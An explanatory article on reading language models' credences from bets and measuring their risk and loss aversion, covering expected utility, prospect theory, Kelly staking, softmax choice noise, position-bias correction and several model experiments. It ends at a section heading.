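# Risk attitudes of language models and the problem of reading their probabilities from bets

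## Why an accepted bet does not reveal a probability

An agent's risk attitude is how its choices between gambles depend on the spread of the possible payoffs as well as their average. Many people would rather take 50 dollars than flip a coin for 100 dollars or nothing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also answer questions about gambles, and researchers study their risk attitudes with methods that economists developed for people.

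Researchers study these attitudes partly because they want to know how likely a model takes some event to be. They can ask the model, but Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set aside a model's reports about its own confidence as evidence that it has any, because the model learned to write by imitating human text. Researchers can instead offer the model a bet that gives it points if the event happens, and see what it will give up for them. But the model's choice depends both on how likely it takes the event to be and on how it values the points, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot infer the probability.

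### Credence, utility and the square-root agent

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reported probability is the number a model states when asked how likely something is, and it may not match the credence that guides the model's choices. Keeling and Street describe two views of what a credence is. Mentalists think it is a real internal state that helps cause behavior, while behaviorists think it is a number that a theorist derives from a pattern of choices. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences in the mentalist sense, but consider the current evidence inconclusive. The problem with bets arises on both views, because inferring a credence from a choice requires an assumption about how the agent chooses.

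The usual assumption is that the agent maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose an option yields outcome o₁ if event E₁ occurs, o₂ if E₂ occurs and so on, and exactly one of the events must occur. With p for credence and u for utility, the expected utility of the option is

EU = p(E₁)·u(o₁) + p(E₂)·u(o₂) + … + p(Eₙ)·u(oₙ)

and an expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the largest sum.

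A hypothetical agent has utility equal to the square root of its points and faces a fair coin flip for 100 points or nothing. The expected payoff is 50 points, but the expected utility is 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5, which is the utility of 25 points. The agent therefore finds the flip exactly as good as a sure 25 points, which is called the flip's certainty equivalent. An agent is risk averse if its certainty equivalents are below the expected payoffs, and risk neutral if the two are equal. The square-root agent is risk averse because each extra point adds less utility than the one before, so the first 25 points add as much utility as the next 75.

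For an expected-utility maximizer, risk attitude consists entirely of this bend, the utility curvature. Other theories distinguish the attitude to risk itself from the value of one more unit of the good. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which tests models on pairs of even-odds bets, lists as a limitation that choices between gambles over money or computer chips involve both. It adds that if a model maximizes the expected amount of a good, this is strong evidence of risk neutrality, unless there is reason to think that each further unit is worth more than the last.

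### From an indifference to a credence

Now replace the coin with an event E whose probability nobody has stated. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sets out the classical step from preference to belief, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Choose a good outcome b and a worse outcome w. Then look for an outcome m in between, such that the agent is indifferent between m for sure and a bet that yields b if E occurs and w otherwise. If the agent maximizes expected utility, the two options have the same expected utility:

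u(m) = p(E)·u(b) + (1 − p(E))·u(w)

Solving for the credence gives

p(E) = (u(m) − u(w)) / (u(b) − u(w))

The ratio stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or multiply every utility by a positive number, so it doesn't matter that utility has no natural zero or unit.

The observer, however, records payoffs, not utilities. The betting-odds formula uses payoffs in place of utilities: p(E) = (m − w)/(b − w), or m/b when a lost bet pays nothing. If utility is linear, u(x) = a + cx with c positive, then a and c cancel and this formula agrees with the one that uses utilities. The payoff formula is right for every credence only if utility is linear between w and b, because the payoff w + p(b − w) must then have the utility u(w) + p(u(b) − u(w)) for every p from 0 to 1.

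Suppose the square-root agent finds a sure 36 points as good as a bet that yields 100 points if E occurs and nothing otherwise. Its utilities for 36, 100 and 0 points are 6, 10 and 0, so its credence in E is 6/10, or 0.60. A reader who assumes linear utility infers a credence of 0.36 and wrongly concludes that the agent thinks E is unlikely.

A linear reading of a bet against E is also too low. The agent's credence that E will not occur is 0.40, but its certainty equivalent for 100 points on that side is 16, which gives a linear reading of 0.16. The readings for E and its negation add up to 0.52, whereas probabilities should add up to 1. The shortfall indicates that some assumption has failed, but not which one, since an agent with incoherent beliefs could produce it too. Narrowing the gap between payoffs reduces the error. If the bet leaves the agent with either 100 or 64 points, the certainty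 equivalent at credence 0.60 is about 84.6 points and the linear reading rises to 0.57, because a short piece of the utility curve is nearly straight. However, the options then differ little in utility, so an agent that chooses erratically will pick the worse one more often.

### Losses, decision weights and wording

Knowing the utility curve would still not be enough if the agent does not maximize expected utility, and people often don't. Neth uses a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Some people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No utilities fit both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the second choice requires 0.10·u(5 million) to exceed 0.11·u(1 million). Adding 0.89·u(1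 million) to both sides gives the gamble in the first pair a higher expected utility than the sure million, which contradicts the first choice. Neth argues that such people plausibly still have credences, but that we cannot recover them from the ratio of utilities.

Prospect theory is the best-known attempt to describe how people do choose. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people value gains and losses instead of final holdings, and that decision weights take the place of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and fitted a specific form to data. For a bet that gains x with probability p and otherwise loses y, the value is

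V = π⁺(p)·v(x) + π⁻(1 − p)·v(−y)

where v(x) = x^α for a gain and v(−y) = −λ·y^β for a loss. The weighting function for gains is

π⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the one for losses has the same form with its own exponent, δ. The formula contains two departures from expected utility. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and lambda (λ) is the ratio of the two weights. Probability weighting means giving an outcome a decision weight that differs from its probability, even when that probability is known. Among the 25 graduate students in the 1992 experiment, the median estimates were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values a stated 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.19, and a stated 90% chance gets 0.71.

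These numbers come from people, and a language model's may differ, but they give a sense of how far a reading can go wrong. The students' median price for a 50% chance of 100 dollars was 36 dollars, the same as the square-root agent's price for its bet on E. An observer who saw only that price would infer a probability of 0.36 by assuming linear utility or 0.60 by assuming square-root utility, but the true probability was 0.50. The students valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars and a 95% chance at 78 dollars, so an observer who assumed linear utility would overestimate the first probability and underestimate the second.

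Loss aversion matters most when the observer sees only whether the agent accepts or refuses. If a bet wins 100 points when E occurs and loses 100 otherwise, a risk-neutral agent accepts it at any credence above 0.50. An agent with a loss-aversion coefficient (lambda) of 2.25 and no probability weighting accepts only above 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. At a credence of 0.65 it refuses, and an observer who assumes risk neutrality would wrongly conclude that it considers E no more likely than not.

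An agent may also choose differently when the same options are described differently, for instance as gains or as losses. This is called a framing effect. For example, an agent could receive 100 points and then possibly lose 60, or receive 40 and then possibly gain 60. Either way it ends with 40 or 100 points, but only the first description contains a loss. If the agent chooses differently under the two descriptions, an observer who infers a probability from each choice will get two different probabilities for the same event.

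### What a stake reveals

Some experiments let the agent decide how much to bet, in the hope that the amount shows how strongly it believes. Consider an even-odds bet, in which a win adds the stake to the agent's wealth and a loss removes it. An agent with credence 0.7 that stakes a fraction f of its wealth, taking that wealth as 1, has the expected utility

0.7·u(1 + f) + 0.3·u(1 − f)

With linear utility, the agent's expected utility is 1 + 0.4f, which increases with f, so the agent stakes everything. It would do the same at a credence of 0.51. With logarithmic utility, the best stake solves 0.7/(1 + f) = 0.3/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.40. Gamblers call this rule for choosing a stake the Kelly criterion.

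*A resource theory of gambling* (2025) places the Kelly rule in a larger family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion, meaning that the agent's relative risk aversion stays the same at every level of wealth. In the standard form, u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ measures the aversion and the logarithm takes over at ρ = 1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasting by language models, uses this family to convert a forecast into a bet under a chosen risk preference, and identifies its own all-in betting rule as the risk-neutral case. For an even-odds bet and any ρ above zero, the best stake on an event with credence p above one half satisfies

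(1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/ρ)

An observer can use this equation in both directions, as the table does.

| Utility | Stake at credence 0.7 | Credence behind a 40% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (ρ = 0) | 100% | 0.50, where every stake is equally good |
| Square root (ρ = 0.5) | 69% | 0.60 |
| Logarithmic (ρ = 1) | 40% | 0.70 |
| ρ = 2 | 21% | 0.84 |

### Two experiments with language models

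In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had models bet a made-up currency. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted which answers would be right. In one condition they only predicted. In the other they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, starting with a million coins and instructions to maximize their final balance. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be chance (p = .089). Accuracy differed more by stake size. Of the 170 bets of at least 40,000 coins, 168 (about 99%) were right, compared with about 74% of the 871 bets of 1,000 coins or fewer.

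So a large stake was a good sign that a prediction would turn out right, which helps anyone deciding which predictions to trust. But the stakes do not show whether the models' credence in those predictions was, say, 0.99 or 0.80. A bettor with logarithmic utility and a million coins who stakes 1,000 of them on a single even-odds bet has a credence of about 0.5005, yet the models' predictions with stakes of that size or less came true three times in four. Either the models were badly underconfident, or something other than credence kept their stakes low.

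Several factors besides confidence could have affected the stakes. The models placed 150 bets per round out of one bankroll, so in the first round they could stake fewer than 7,000 coins per bet on average. A risk-neutral bettor under those rules would put nearly everything on about ten predictions and one coin on each of the others, however confident it was about them. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round, and those 150 bets make up about a sixth of all the small bets. The figures also pool the rounds. The average bankroll grew from 1.0 million coins at the start to 4.3 million before the fourth round, while accuracy rose from 75% to 87%. Part of the link between stake and accuracy may therefore exist because the models had both more coins and more feedback in later rounds. The betting prompt also described the model as "an expert gambler", which could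 change its willingness to take risks without changing its beliefs.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' bets with their confidence. They measured each model's confidence on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using both a probability that the model wrote out and the probabilities it gave to the answers "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they stated a market probability, gave the model 100 dollars and asked it to bet so as to maximize either linear or logarithmic utility. A warm-up with a fair coin and a mispriced market showed that most of the seven models could do the task. There, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet the optimal amount every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side. On the Metaculus questions, however, each model bet on the side its confidence favored at most 79% of the time, and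 the GPT models bet against it more often than not.

The side of a bet is better evidence of a model's credence than the size of the bet. An expected-utility maximizer that is risk-neutral or risk-averse to any degree gains from a bet on Yes only if its credence in Yes exceeds the market price. Risk aversion from utility curvature therefore cannot explain a bet on the side that the model's credence disfavors at that price. Loss aversion can, within limits, because the prompt required a bet. Suppose Yes is priced at 0.25 and an agent must stake a fixed sum. If its loss-aversion coefficient (lambda) is 2.25 and its values are otherwise linear, it will bet on No until its credence in Yes reaches about 0.33. Probability weighting can have a similar effect for unlikely events. Neither effect looks large enough to account for models that bet against their stated confidence most of the time.

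Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch between the models' reported probabilities and their bets, and consider both plausible. Either the methods of eliciting confidence miss whatever the model acts on, or the model has no stable confidence. They also report that a model's choice of side correlated at about 90% between the linear and logarithmic versions. This could reflect a hidden credence that differs from the reported one, or a constant bias from the prompt. The sample prompt they give has a single worked example, a bet on Yes. The mismatch is good evidence that the reported probability does not drive these models' bets, but it does not show what probability, if any, does.

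The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones behave more consistently. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) presented the same decisions in three forms: as an instruction to act above a given probability, as costs for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher inferred belief to act when the prompt described a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the difference but take no position on whether it does. A risk-neutral agent should accept a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one otherwise at any credence above one third. A lambda of 2.25 alone would raise that threshold from 0.33 to 0.53 without changing the agent's belief.

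## Removing sampling noise and position bias from a model's choices

The examples so far assumed that an agent gives the same answer whenever it faces the same bet. But a language model may accept a bet on one request and refuse it on the next, and it may change its answer when the order of the two options is reversed. An observer who attributes either kind of variation to the model's beliefs will infer the wrong probability, even with the right utility curve.

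### From a token to a choice probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each one it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. To measure a preference, a researcher describes two options, labels them A and B, and asks the model to answer with a single letter. If the model's weights are public, the researcher can read the logits of both letters from one run. If the developer hides the logits, the researcher sends the same prompt many times and counts how often the model gives each letter.

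Counting sampled choices is much less precise. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two methods on brand choices at a temperature of 1. Their averages over 1,000 runs were nearly identical, but the sampled choices varied far more from run to run. If the true choice probability is 0.65, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.11, so it could easily come out at 0.5 or 0.8.

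Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum in the denominator. Taking logarithms gives

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (z_A − z_B)/τ

This is only arithmetic. The economic assumption is that the gap between the logits is proportional to the gap in utility, with a positive constant κ that is the same for every question:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (κ/τ)·(U_A − U_B)

This is the logit choice rule. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that softmax is equivalent to a random utility model, which economists have long used for human choices. If we add to each logit an independent random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution and multiplied by τ, and pick the token with the highest total, the choice probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Economists have to assume a distribution for the noise in human choices, but the distribution for a language model is known because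 the sampling software generates the noise.

Any two logits from a single prompt fit some pair of utilities, so the equivalence does not show that a model has stable preferences. We would have to test whether the same utilities also fit its logits on other prompts.

### What temperature changes

Take the square-root agent, whose credence in E is 0.60, and let it choose between a bet that pays 100 points if E occurs and a sure number of points. The bet has a utility of 6. If κ is 1, the logit choice rule gives these probabilities of taking the bet:

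| Sure alternative | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points (utility 5) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 36 points (utility 6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 49 points (utility 7) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

A higher temperature moves every frequency toward one half but leaves the indifference point, the offer at which the model takes the bet half the time, at 36 points. How often a model takes a bet is not its credence in the event, because the frequency also depends on the temperature and the size of the offer. The credence affects the frequency only through the indifference point, and the observer still needs the utility curve to convert 36 points into a credence of 0.60.

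Experiments mostly support this. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) found that GPT-4o picked the gamble with the highest expected utility less often as the temperature rose, but warns that temperature settings are not equivalent across providers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The fitted averages for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings.

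Instructing a model to take a bet with a probability equal to its credence would work only if the model could choose with a given probability. Foster (2026) tested this ability in *Do Language Models Mix?* by telling six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. Without a random-number tool, none of them did so reliably.

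### The mirror correction

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its label or its place in the list. The usual model adds a premium b to the log-odds of the favored label. Suppose option A is a bet and option B is a sure payment, and let v be the log-odds in favor of the bet based on content alone. The log-odds for A are v + b. If the researcher swaps the two options, so that A is the sure payment, the log-odds for A become −v + b. Half the sum of the two numbers is b, and half their difference is v.

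Suppose the log-odds for A are 1.8 in the original order and 0.6 after the swap. The premium is (1.8 + 0.6)/2 = 1.2 and the preference is (1.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The corrected probability of choosing the bet is 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 0.65, compared with a raw probability of 0.86 in the original order.

A researcher who has only sampled letters may average the choice shares instead. In this example the model takes the bet 86% of the time when it is A and 35% of the time when it is B, which averages to 61%. This average is closer to one half than the corrected probability is, and the gap grows with the premium. With a premium of 5 and the same preference of 0.6, the average would be 50.4%, and a few dozen samples would probably contain almost nothing but the letter A. Averaging still gives exactly one half when the preference is zero, so it identifies the indifference point correctly, but it underestimates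 the strength of any other preference.

Unlike temperature, an uncorrected premium moves the indifference point. If the square-root agent has a premium of 1.2 for the letter A and κ is 1, it needs at least 23 points to give up the bet when the bet is labeled B, but at least 52 when it is labeled A. Even an observer who knows the utility curve would infer a credence of 0.48 from the first layout and 0.72 from the second. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the premium is in the logits.

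Researchers disagree about whether the bias is mainly toward an option's letter or its place in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this literature, including a finding that 43 models favored "A" even with the options in random order. The answer doesn't matter for the mirror correction, which swaps the options' contents and leaves the letters and their places unchanged. It does matter if a researcher shuffles the order but lets each option keep its letter. In *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*, Chen, Domingo and Hayes labeled their gambles F and J and found that GPT-3.5-turbo leaned toward J under all three of their prompts, while GPT-4o had little such bias. They assigned the letters at random. If J had always been the sure payment, GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for that letter would have looked like risk aversion.

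### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster applied these methods to seven models with public weights and five proprietary ones, all of which answered without reasoning first. They asked each model which of two investment portfolios it preferred, describing each portfolio only by its expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%). They set the temperature to 1, ran every query in a separate session, and presented most questions in both layouts.

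Before estimating risk aversion they ran six consistency checks, each with a score from 0 to 1:

- Completeness is the probability that the answer is one of the offered letters.
- Reflexivity uses two identical portfolios. An even split between the letters scores 1 and a split of 75 to 25 scores 0.5.
- Monotonicity requires the model to favor a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk.
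- Transitivity requires that a model that favors a over b and b over c also favors a over c.
- Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the menu gains a third that is worse than both.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other scores and the estimated risk aversion, β.

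| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
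| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they nearly always picked the same letter when the options were identical. Buchanan and Foster write that this has no economic consequence, since the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. The seven models with public weights never picked the same letter in both layouts in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so in 14% of comparisons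 that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the portfolios had equal estimated utility. This is a problem for measuring certainty equivalents, because researchers have to look for the point of indifference, where position most often determines the choice.

The premium also varies from question to question. Gemma 4's reflexivity score is zero to four decimal places, which requires an average premium of more than 10 in log-odds on identical portfolios. On the questions used to estimate risk aversion, its average premium was below 0.6 in absolute value. This fits a suggestion in *Utility Engineering* that a model that is indifferent but has to choose will always pick the same letter. Asked to choose between a car and 3,000 dollars, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it consistently took the money at 10,000 dollars and the car at 1,000. A constant premium could also produce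 GPT-4o's answers, because it would outweigh any small preference, but it could not explain why Gemma 4's premium is so much larger when the options are identical.

The mirror correction works even if the premium varies between questions, as long as it is the same in both layouts of each question. Measuring an average premium once and subtracting it from every question is much riskier. For Qwen 3 (8B), the average premium was 0.30 in favor of the first option on one set of questions and about 0.97 in favor of the second on randomly drawn questions.

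Scores for independence were also low. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which means that adding a clearly inferior third portfolio shifted the log-odds between the other two by at least 2.7 on average, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. A certainty equivalent measured with two options may therefore not hold when there are three.

### The risk-aversion estimates

For the estimates, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

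V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The term in parentheses is the expected squared return, so the whole expression is the expected utility of an agent with utility function x − βx². A positive β means risk aversion. For models with public weights, they regressed the corrected logit gaps from 680 questions on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ². For proprietary models, they fitted the logit choice rule to 20 answers per layout on 400 questions. In both cases β is a ratio of two slopes, so κ and τ cancel.

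The estimates of β were all positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. An agent with a β below about 0.0076 prefers a portfolio with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation. Qwen 3 (8B) would therefore choose the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 would choose the safer one.

The scale κ varied about forty-fold across the seven models. If one portfolio is better by three units of V, Gemma 4 picks it about 99% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) about 53% of the time, before any position bias. An observer who read these shares as degrees of confidence would be badly misled. The scale also affects how to read the reflexivity scores. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best score in the table, but because its κ is small, its average premium of 0.17 is worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return (with the squared-return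 term held fixed), the most of any model. Gemma 4's average premium is worth about 0.4 points.

Differences between models are less certain than the small standard errors suggest, because the estimates depend on how the prompt is worded. With the same portfolios in a terse, table-like prompt, the estimates fell for the two models that had been most risk-averse, from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral 3 and from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk neutral, for Llama 3.1 (8B). Buchanan and Foster tried three wordings, and the estimates for all seven models stayed positive under each.

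They then trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a chosen β. For each training question, they computed the log-odds that an agent with the target β would have, and adjusted the weights to bring the model's logit gap closer to that number. On new questions, a model with a target of 0.0001 had an estimated β of 0.000087, and one with a target of 0.0045 had 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors away from its target. The training worked, though, because the errors are small in absolute terms.

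Both trained models also scored above 0.98 on reflexivity and at least 0.80 on independence. Besides teaching a utility function, the training penalized the models for favoring a letter and for reacting to an inferior third option. Without those penalties, an earlier version with the nearly risk-neutral target scored only 0.61 on reflexivity and 0.36 on independence. This experiment is a good test of the estimator because the right answer was known in advance, but it is weaker evidence about untrained models because the training and the estimator used the same quadratic formula.

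### Deliberation, quadratic utility and the model of noise

A model that answers with a single letter can't deliberate first, and it may choose differently if it can. Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller models explain their reasoning before answering. All four remained risk averse, though two became less so and two more so. Reasoning did not remove the position bias. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the average premium rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Even after adjusting for a larger κ, it was equivalent to about three times as much expected return as before.

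Newer models that reason show the same thing more clearly. Foster had his six models play a game against an unseen opponent. In one version, the payoffs gave no reason to favor either action, yet in one of the two roles every model chose the first-listed action at least 96% of the time. Because Foster listed each action first equally often, the pooled shares were near one half, and someone who saw only those would think the models were choosing at random.

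The result that temperature does not move the indifference point is exact only for one-token answers. When a model reasons before answering, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the logits of the final letter depend on that reasoning.

Quadratic utility has a known defect: it eventually falls as returns rise. At Ministral 3's β of 0.0114, utility peaks at a return of about 44%, so the fitted function ranks a 44% return above a 60% return. Returns above the peak are a realistic possibility, since the portfolios' standard deviations are as high as 55%. Most of the portfolios could also lose money, and the prompt does not give the full distribution of returns, so β may combine utility curvature with loss aversion. It is therefore better treated as a summary of these choices than as a measurement of curvature.

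Replacing the quadratic with a more plausible function is difficult because agents with different levels of risk aversion can take a gamble equally often. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, consider a gamble that pays 60 dollars with probability 0.1 and 1 dollar otherwise, against a sure 5 dollars. Suppose an agent has constant relative risk aversion ρ and follows the logit choice rule with κ/τ equal to 1. An agent with ρ = 0.5 (square-root utility) takes the gamble about 25% of the time, but so does an agent with ρ of about 1.15, so an observer cannot tell them apart from this frequency. This happens because the standard formula shrinks the utility difference toward zero as ρ becomes large, and the noise then pushes the choice back toward an even split.

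Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the predicted probability of choosing the riskier option falls steadily with risk aversion only if the utility difference between the riskier and the safer option does too. The usual utility functions, with constant relative or absolute risk aversion, violate this condition for every pair of gambles where neither is better at all levels of risk aversion. In data from 253 people, the standard method estimated risk aversion, ρ, at 0.66, while a method that puts the noise in ρ estimated it at 0.75. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The quadratic form satisfies the condition because its utility difference is linear in β, which is why Buchanan and Foster impose this requirement.

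Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, reply that the criticism is valid but goes too far. Some pairs of gambles are bad tests of risk aversion, since an extremely cautious agent looks only at the worst outcome and may find it equally bad in both. They also show that for a choice between a gamble and a sure payment, such as a bet on an event against a sure number of points, the problem disappears if the noise applies to certainty equivalents instead of utilities. For a language model, this means assuming that logit gaps are proportional to differences in points rather than in utility, and nothing about softmax makes either assumption more plausible.

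A model's choices may not come from a single utility function plus noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and the people in moral dilemmas. If a model chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, any random utility model with independent, identically distributed noise implies that it chooses a over c at least as often as the larger of those two shares. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain in nearly all combinations of model and task, and the inconsistency remained when the prompt and the order were fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did, although a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 (31B) in three of the four tasks.

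The near-perfect transitivity scores for portfolios do not contradict this, because transitivity depends only on which option the model favors, not on how strongly. Portfolios described by two numbers may also be easier to rank consistently than jokes. Researchers who want to use the strength of a model's preferences between bets should still test this rule first.

### A checklist for choice experiments

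1. Swap the options. Ask every question in both layouts and keep both answers, because the average hides how often position decided. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, had four recent models choose between pairs of personal qualities, with reasoning turned off. Nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped with the order for Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B.

2. Vary the labels. Foster used three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning each pair to the actions and both listing orders, which makes twelve versions of each question. When the models answered immediately, Nemotron 3.5 chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W.

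3. Repeat each question in fresh conversations, because earlier answers in a conversation can influence later ones. Report the temperature and the number of samples. Near a choice share of one half, Foster's 480 replies per decision problem gave a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and 120 replies gave about nine.

4. Report invalid answers and refusals, and how they vary with the payoffs. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the offered letters in the portfolio experiment. If a model refuses mainly when the possible loss is large, dropping its refusals leaves a sample in which small losses are overrepresented. Forcing an answer has its own cost, since models that are reluctant to choose may, as Chawla and colleagues note, say that they are picking at random.

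## Measuring risk aversion and loss aversion with stated chances

When an agent is told a gamble's chance, such as a 50% chance of 100 points, and accepts it, its choice depends only on how it values the payoffs. Researchers can therefore measure a model's risk attitude on gambles with stated chances and use the result to interpret its bets on events. This works only if the model's risk attitude stays the same across kinds of questions, but many models' attitudes change.

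### Lottery lists and certainty equivalents

In a list of paired lotteries, each row offers a safer gamble and a riskier one, and the riskier one becomes more attractive from row to row. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models one such list from an earlier survey in Nanjing. The safer gamble pays either 2 or 1.60 units of money, and the riskier one pays either 3.85 or 0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth.

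A risk-neutral agent switches to the riskier gamble in the fifth row, where its expected payoff is 1.975 and the safer gamble's is 1.80. The square-root agent switches in the seventh. If utility has the form x^α, the exponent α is 1 minus the relative risk aversion ρ, and an α of 1 is risk neutral. A switch in the seventh row then means that α is between about 0.32 and 0.59, so a list gives only a range for α. The tenth row offers a choice between a sure 2 and a sure 3.85, and a participant who picks the 2 has probably misunderstood the task.

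Bisection to a certainty equivalent gives a more precise answer:

1. Offer a 50% chance of 100 points against a sure amount, say 40 points.
2. Lower the sure amount if the agent takes it, and raise it if the agent takes the gamble. Halve the size of the step each time.
3. Stop when the agent takes the gamble about half the time.

The square-root agent takes the sure 40 points, prefers the gamble to 20, takes 30, and is indifferent at 25. Indifference means that 25^α = 0.5·100^α. In general, if c is the certainty equivalent of a chance p of winning x, and otherwise nothing, then

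α = ln p / ln(c/x)

which here is ln 0.5 / ln 0.25 = 0.5.

A single wrong answer early in the search can send it into the wrong half of the range. Repeating each offer, or using a full series of offers, is safer. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and each of eleven sure amounts, from 5 to 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. The gap between the sure amounts limits the precision of the estimate. A risk-neutral model that takes the gamble at 9 tokens and the sure payment at 10 gets a fitted certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which the formula converts to an exponent of 0.93 instead of 1.

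### Mixed gambles

Measuring loss aversion requires gambles with possible losses. Researchers offer the agent a 50% chance of winning G and a 50% chance of losing L, with the option to refuse and get nothing. They vary both amounts to find the boundary where the agent accepts half the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares this boundary with lines of the form G = λL. If an agent accepts half the time when it could win 150 or lose 100, its λ is 1.5.

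That reading assumes values are otherwise linear. If gains and losses share the exponent α, then λ = (G/L)^α. An agent indifferent to a gamble that wins 400 or loses 100 has a λ of 4 if its values are linear, but only 2 if they follow the square root. If gains and losses have different exponents, λ is the ratio of the two weights only at a stake of one unit, so switching the currency from pounds to pence changes λ.

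Now replace the coin with an event E and let the agent win or lose the same stake s. With a shared exponent, the agent accepts if

p·s^α > (1 − p)·λ·s^α

The stake and the exponent cancel, so the decision rule is the same as with linear values, p > λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 0.67 when λ is 2 and 0.55 when λ is 1.2.

### Early studies, 2022 to 2024

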